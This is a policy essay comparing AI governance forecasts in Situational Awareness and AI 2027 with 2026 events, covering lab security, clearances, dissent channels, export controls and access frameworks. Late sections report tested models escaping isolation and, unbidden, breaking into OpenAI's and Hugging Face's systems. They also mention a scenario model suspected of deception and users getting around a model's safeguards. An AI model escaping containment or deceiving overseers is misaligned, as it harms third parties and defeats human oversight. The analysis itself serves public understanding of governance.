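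The May clearances make this worse. Some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs or access because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. The fear is reasonable if the goal is secrecy, since someone who believes a project endangers humanity may well talk to a journalist. But these employees are also among the most likely to look for signs of deception and to insist that managers act on them.

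Britain's AI institute has an agreement with OpenBrain to see models before deployment. OpenBrain defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute learns nothing about OpenBrain's internal models. European officials are equally uninformed, because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models in Europe. In August the US gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3. By October they realize they have been seeing obsolete models. A better agreement would have covered internal use, where AI 2027 places most of the danger.

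Congress learns about Agent-4 from a leak to a newspaper. The clearances were supposed to prevent such leaks, and this one does some harm, because every foreign government learns what the model can do and Chinese and Russian propagandists get material. The leak also creates much of the public pressure that helps persuade the Oversight Committee to slow down in one of the endings, though the White House was already nervous and might have acted anyway.

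By then, about ten people in OpenBrain's silo have at least a year's experience aligning AI smarter than humans. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, several dozen outsiders join, adding expertise and reducing groupthink. If they were needed in October, they would have been at least as useful in the spring, before the company depended on Agent-4.

### Ways to let critics in

The government could clear outside researchers before it needs them. At the average speed of 2026, a researcher would have had to apply in mid-February 2027 to receive a Top Secret clearance in mid-October. Moving someone who already has one is much quicker, taking about two days within the Defense Department, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A reserve of several dozen cleared specialists could therefore join a lab within days of a warning. Each would add some risk of espionage, but the lab could limit this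 by letting them query a model without showing them how to build it.

Outsiders can also do useful work without seeing the most sensitive secrets. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a separate team, with lighter clearances, develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. This team could work with foreign governments because it wouldn't need access to the most advanced models.

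She proposes a dissent channel for employees inside, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An engineer there who thinks a decision is unsafe can take the case to a panel of three, ideally experts outside the engineer's own chain of command, and appeal the result. In the AGI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. But with only ten alignment specialists in the silo, managers could often guess who had complained.

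Legal protection is therefore important, and existing American law has gaps. It protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An employee who suspected Agent-4 might struggle to show such a danger, because the evidence was circumstantial and nobody had been hurt. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A special inspector general with technical staff could also investigate the project for Congress. Inspectors general already send Congress regular reports, with secret material removed from the public versions, so legislators would not have to wait for a leak.

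She would also let any technical employee stop a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can halt production. A spy could abuse this power, so senior staff would have to approve any pause longer than an hour.

A civilian board of technical experts would make the most important decisions. Before each new stage, including any expansion of a model's access to other systems, the project's technical staff would have to show that the step was safe. The board would then have to approve it by a supermajority. Under this rule, OpenBrain's managers could not have put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity without the board's approval. If the board required two-thirds, the 6–4 vote that keeps the model in use in AI 2027 would also fail.

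Congress would have to give the board its powers, whereas the government in AI 2027 relies on a contract and never seeks legislation. There is some interest in legislation, as a 2026 draft bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though they would not necessarily have a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that few people have the right expertise, and that nobody yet knows how to prove that a very advanced model is safe. A board that took its standard seriously might have to stop the project for a long time, and officials who had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board.

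## What did the scenarios imply for 2025–2026, and what happened?

By December 5, 2026, the dates had passed for several claims in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, but not for the most dramatic ones. Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge between late 2026 and 2028. In *AI 2027*, the government first adds security requirements in February 2027. As of December 2026, no federal rule required AI labs to protect their weights, which is consistent with both forecasts.

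| Claim | Source | Implied date | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs leak key AGI secrets to China | Situational Awareness | June 2025 to June 2026 | No public proof either way |
| Washington's mood turns somber | Situational Awareness | 2026–2027 | Partly: officials treat new models as a security problem but still oppose broad regulation |
| The Project begins | Situational Awareness | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not begun, and the period has only just opened |
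| The leading lab is at SL2 | *AI 2027* | Early 2026 | Plausible, but nobody certifies levels |
| It reaches SL3 by its own effort | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | Companies tightened security, level unknown |
| Defense contracts grow | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 | Yes, from 2025, with Anthropic a partial exception |
| The state adds security requirements | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | None published, only voluntary help |
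| China steals a leading model's weights, and officers join the security team | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | Not yet due, and no public proof of such a theft |

### Have the secrets leaked?

The date by which Aschenbrenner expected the leak, June 2026, has passed. Nobody has publicly proved that China has the labs' most important methods. Proving that China doesn't have them would be just as hard, because a spy can memorize a method without leaving a trace in network traffic logs.

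Aschenbrenner warned about theft of the methods used to produce a model, but the best public evidence concerns a different kind of theft. The House Homeland Security Committee found that China's apparent progress rests largely on capabilities extracted from American models. This probably refers mostly to distillation, which copies a model's behavior without revealing the methods that produced it.

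*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a mid-2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main predictions. It rated three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was his prediction that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade.

Aschenbrenner thought American labs would pull years ahead once they stopped publishing, unless their new methods leaked. If the methods did leak, his forecast about open models was wrong because the security failure he warned about happened. If Chinese companies instead distilled American models or found the methods themselves, secrecy protected the American lead less than he believed. The models' performance alone can't show which explanation is right, but evidence from court cases or defectors might.

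An engineer allegedly planted a recording device at OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, but a bug in a meeting room picks up conversation, which is how a short algorithmic secret would most easily leak. If the accusation is true, it supports Aschenbrenner's view that labs should worry about secrets early, though it wouldn't be conclusive.

### What the companies did by themselves

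OpenBrain moves from SL2 to SL3 in the first half of 2026 without help from the state. Real companies also tightened their security voluntarily, and some started earlier.

In May 2025, Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 model under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which match a model's safeguards to the danger it poses. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it added stricter filters and stronger protection for the weights. Unlike RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders, ASL-3 does not require security that can stop sophisticated insiders. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites Anthropic's upgrade and a similar one at OpenAI as evidence that the scenario's forecast of biological capabilities was on track.

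By late 2026, the labs had changed their offices for fear of spies. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, which also separates its private meeting rooms from its public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. In August 2025, OpenAI hired a head of corporate security who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a retired general who once ran the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

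Real labs are ahead of *AI 2027* in guarding conversations. They began at least six months before May 2027, without being ordered to, whereas OpenBrain's researchers still work in an ordinary office that month.

Outsiders can't tell whether any lab reached SL3 by mid-2026. Dean forecast that by December 2026 the leading American company would be at 3.3 for protecting weights and 2.4 for protecting secrets. Closed buildings and staff vetting mainly protect secrets, so the 2.4 forecast may have been too low, but no published test would confirm that.

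There is also reason to doubt that companies would go much further alone. In its filing for a stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that states and competitors might pressure staff after they joined. A company that expects such attacks will pay for some protection. But IFP, a think tank, points out that the company suffers only part of the harm if they succeed. For example, a foreign state could plant a back door for use in a future war without affecting the company's peacetime profits. IFP judged from the leading companies' public commitments that they had no plans to secure their systems robustly.

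### Two presidential documents

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The government published it on June 5, the same day he signed a separate memorandum on AI and national security.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), begins by stating that the US refuses to stifle innovation with overly burdensome regulation. It then commits the US to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its later sections requires an AI company to protect its weights or secrets.

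Much of the order concerns the government's own computers, along with those of hospitals, banks and utilities that hackers might attack with AI. The section on frontier models creates a classified test of hacking ability. If a model scores high enough, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may also choose those partners with officials. The order mentions insider risk only once, in a condition on the government's access that protects a company's model from leaks by officials, not from spies inside the company.

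All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. That does not rule out officials using powers from other laws to license models.

The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with lab security more directly. It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials until October 3 to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The officials may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, join in break-in tests, support security research and strengthen the protection of datacenters. Aschenbrenner wanted labs and the government to cooperate on much the same things in his second stage. He also wanted clearances and isolation, which the memorandum doesn't mention for private labs. Companies can turn down any of the help the memorandum offers.

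The memorandum's rules on government purchases are much firmer. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. With limited exceptions, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Officials here use contracts to protect the government from its suppliers, whereas in *AI 2027* they use a defense contract to protect OpenBrain from spies.

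Breaking Defense read the memorandum as an invitation to every American AI company except Anthropic, although the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model and the text allowed a waiver. So the predicted growth in defense work happened, but one of the strongest labs was partly shut out of it. That weakens the method of control in *AI 2027*, because officials can't easily add security terms to a contract with a company they are trying not to buy from.

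Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic that more closely matches the story's embedded officers. Under it, cleared AI specialists help to test and harden commercial models. The journal describes this as the integration of Anthropic's engineers, which suggests that company staff work with the agency rather than that officers run the company's security. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September, but outsiders can't know whether the annex contains more about the labs.

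### Eighteen days without two models

On June 12, ten days after the order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the government reportedly issued the order because an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. A user who did so could find unknown flaws in software and write working programs to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*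 (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The department relented in two steps. In a June 26 letter, it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Another letter on June 30 ended the license requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

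The letter's legal basis was shaky. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence agencies. Mayer Brown points out that the rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners. The department had also said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats the question as unsettled. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

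Although the letter had a weak legal basis, Anthropic complied within a day, and the restriction ended before a court could do much about it. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). In *Situational Awareness*, the state acts after scientists, executives and officials reach a consensus, whereas in June 2026 a single department acted on a warning about one product.

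This was direct control, since it bound Anthropic whether or not the company wanted government business. It also covered the lab's own foreign staff. In *AI 2027*, some foreign employees lose their jobs or access when the government demands clearances in May 2027. The real government imposed a broader rule on foreign staff eleven months earlier, though after two weeks it exempted them from the rule for Mythos 5. The department wanted to keep foreigners from using the models' hacking capabilities, and its letter didn't ask Anthropic for better guards, closer vetting or an air gap. A license requirement would not have stopped someone who stole the weights from using them.

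The tools available in this episode were also crude. Export law let officials cut off access at once but gave them no obvious way to demand a particular repair. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for intermediate options.

### Who may use the next model

After June, the government's influence moved to the period before release. On June 26, another American developer announced that it had shown the government its new models in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step.

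By July, officials were reportedly deciding who got access to frontier AI models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes CNBC's reporting on a program called Gold Eagle. Anthropic had previously chosen who could use Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar program. Two anonymous sources told CNBC that both companies now needed the government's approval. The White House said participation was voluntary.

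Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the June letters make their account easier to believe, since the Commerce Department had already approved users of Mythos 5 by name. A company whose competitor's products had just been unavailable for 18 days would also have reason to agree to a voluntary request. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress examine how the suspension affects companies' compliance with the order.

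The rules for this arrangement are hard to examine. The order set a deadline of August 1 for the voluntary framework. On August 3, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the White House had asked companies for their views. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still hadn't published the framework. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

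The Congressional Research Service warns that early access may create a new security problem, because a collection of sensitive details about models on federal computers could attract attackers. It also notes that the framework leaves gaps if a major developer refuses to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

### Release came before weights

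From the record, the state appears to have taken control of who could use new models but left companies to decide how to protect the weights. Neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* emphasized this form of state involvement.

The dates alone don't prove this, because the memorandum's offer of security help came a week before the letter to Anthropic. But the government compelled a company to withdraw two models and reportedly went on to approve users, while it only offered help with vetting and datacenters. The government's interest in testing models also predates 2026, since the federal standards agency already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine major models before and after release.

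Release was probably easier to control than security for practical reasons. A product launch is public and has a set date, so an official can stop it with a letter. Protecting weights from a foreign state takes years of work on buildings, chips and staff, and officials would need experts to tell whether a company had done it properly. Officials could see a model's hacking skill in a demonstration, but a weakness in the security around its weights might go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

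There is strong evidence that AI hacking ability prompted the government to act. The order defines a covered frontier model by cyber capability alone, so a model that was equally good at designing biological weapons might not qualify. The letter to Anthropic also followed a warning about hacking ability. This matches the February 2027 briefing on Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, but happened about eight months earlier.

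If escaped test agents mattered much, they probably did so later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of its models' hacking skills, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards to see how dangerous they could be. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, though nobody had told them to target it.

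This was an unusual failure of lab security because the attack went outward, and defenses designed against spies may do little to contain a model. The incident therefore gives governments a reason to regulate labs even if China never steals anything. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) linked such escapes to unpublished safety measures that the government was discussing with companies, and reported that lawmakers were criticizing the government's approach as "ad-hoc". But the June order and letter are based on what people might do with the models, and neither gives an escape as a reason.

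Fear of China was present throughout, but no theft of weights was proven. The memorandum mentions malicious distillation, and the letter to Anthropic cites the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models' abilities. A government can have both concerns without concluding that a lab's security is weak. In the scenarios, the discovery of a theft or of spies is a major reason officials stop trusting labs to run their own security. In 2026 officials intervened before any such discovery became public, so they had less reason to put their own people on a lab's security team.

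### What was still up to the companies

At the end of November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, who write on national security law and policy, argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the government must treat the security of leading labs as a national responsibility and not "a private business decision". Their complaint is evidence of how little had changed in the six months since the June documents, because they could still describe protection of the labs as something companies decided for themselves.

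The memorandum's list of voluntary help shows roughly which decisions those were. A lab could choose how to vet its staff, which of them could use the full weights, whether to let government testers try to break in, and how strongly to guard its datacenters. No federal security standard for private labs required managers to adopt a measure they thought would slow research too much.

OpenAI asked governments to require developers, and the services that host their models, to secure the systems they control. This fits Aschenbrenner's argument about the commons. The request is also partly self-interested, since OpenAI would gain from rules that smaller competitors found hard to afford.

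*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would go further. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazards and the safeguards required at each level, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. The proposal cites as precedent the Pentagon's practice of stationing its own staff in weapons contractors' factories to watch the work.

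The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, near the end of the period in which Aschenbrenner expected The Project.

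The evaluators would be the nearest real counterpart to the officials who join OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. Those officials help the company keep China out, while the evaluators would mainly check on the company itself. The evaluators would also answer to a regulator created by law instead of a committee created by contract.

### How close were the models to the story?

In *AI 2027*, the government reacts to what the models can do, so the scenario's predictions should be checked against AI capabilities as well as dates. If AI had progressed at half the predicted speed, there would be no reason to expect the government measures by February 2027, when the scenario places them.

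At first, AI seemed to be progressing more slowly than predicted. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the events of 2025 with its scenario and found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the prediction. Counting every prediction equally would put the overall pace at 75%, but the group preferred to average by category because nearly half of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

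At 65% of the story's pace, its February 2027 security measures would be delayed by about a year, to February 2028. The story places them 22 months after its publication in April 2025, and the same progress would take about 34 months (22 ÷ 0.65) at the slower pace.

The group also found that the real leaders were within about two months of one another, whereas OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. Tighter rules for a single company, like those in OpenBrain's contract, would therefore have protected much less in 2026 than they do in the story.

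The forecast dates moved earlier again over 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier.

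The largest change came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup of this size less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

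The group concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the story, which makes the real November 2026 equivalent to the story's April 2027. By that point in the story, the theft of Agent-2 has brought military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain. The real government had done nothing comparable to protect weights. If its response depended on AI's effect on research in the way the story assumes, it was already late to act.

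This comparison is much less certain than one between dates. It depends on an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3x and 3x. If AI caused the same share of the speedup throughout that range, its own effect would be between about 1.2x and 2.4x. At the low end, the labs would probably be behind the scenario, and at the high end they would be even further ahead of it. Officials also don't react directly to research speed, which they may never see, and in June they reacted to hacking.

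FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives some outside support for the broader picture. Its forecasters studied the group's models before publication and expected slower progress, partly because they thought governments would intervene. A year later, they found many of the story's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. The intervention they expected came in June but lasted less than three weeks.

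The November update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It says China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and maybe its weights. All its co-authors share these views, including Dean, who wrote the 2025 security forecast.

Labs have little time to prove them wrong. The SL5 Task Force aims to give labs the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If the new forecast is right, the first AI that can replace those researchers will arrive before any lab has that option.
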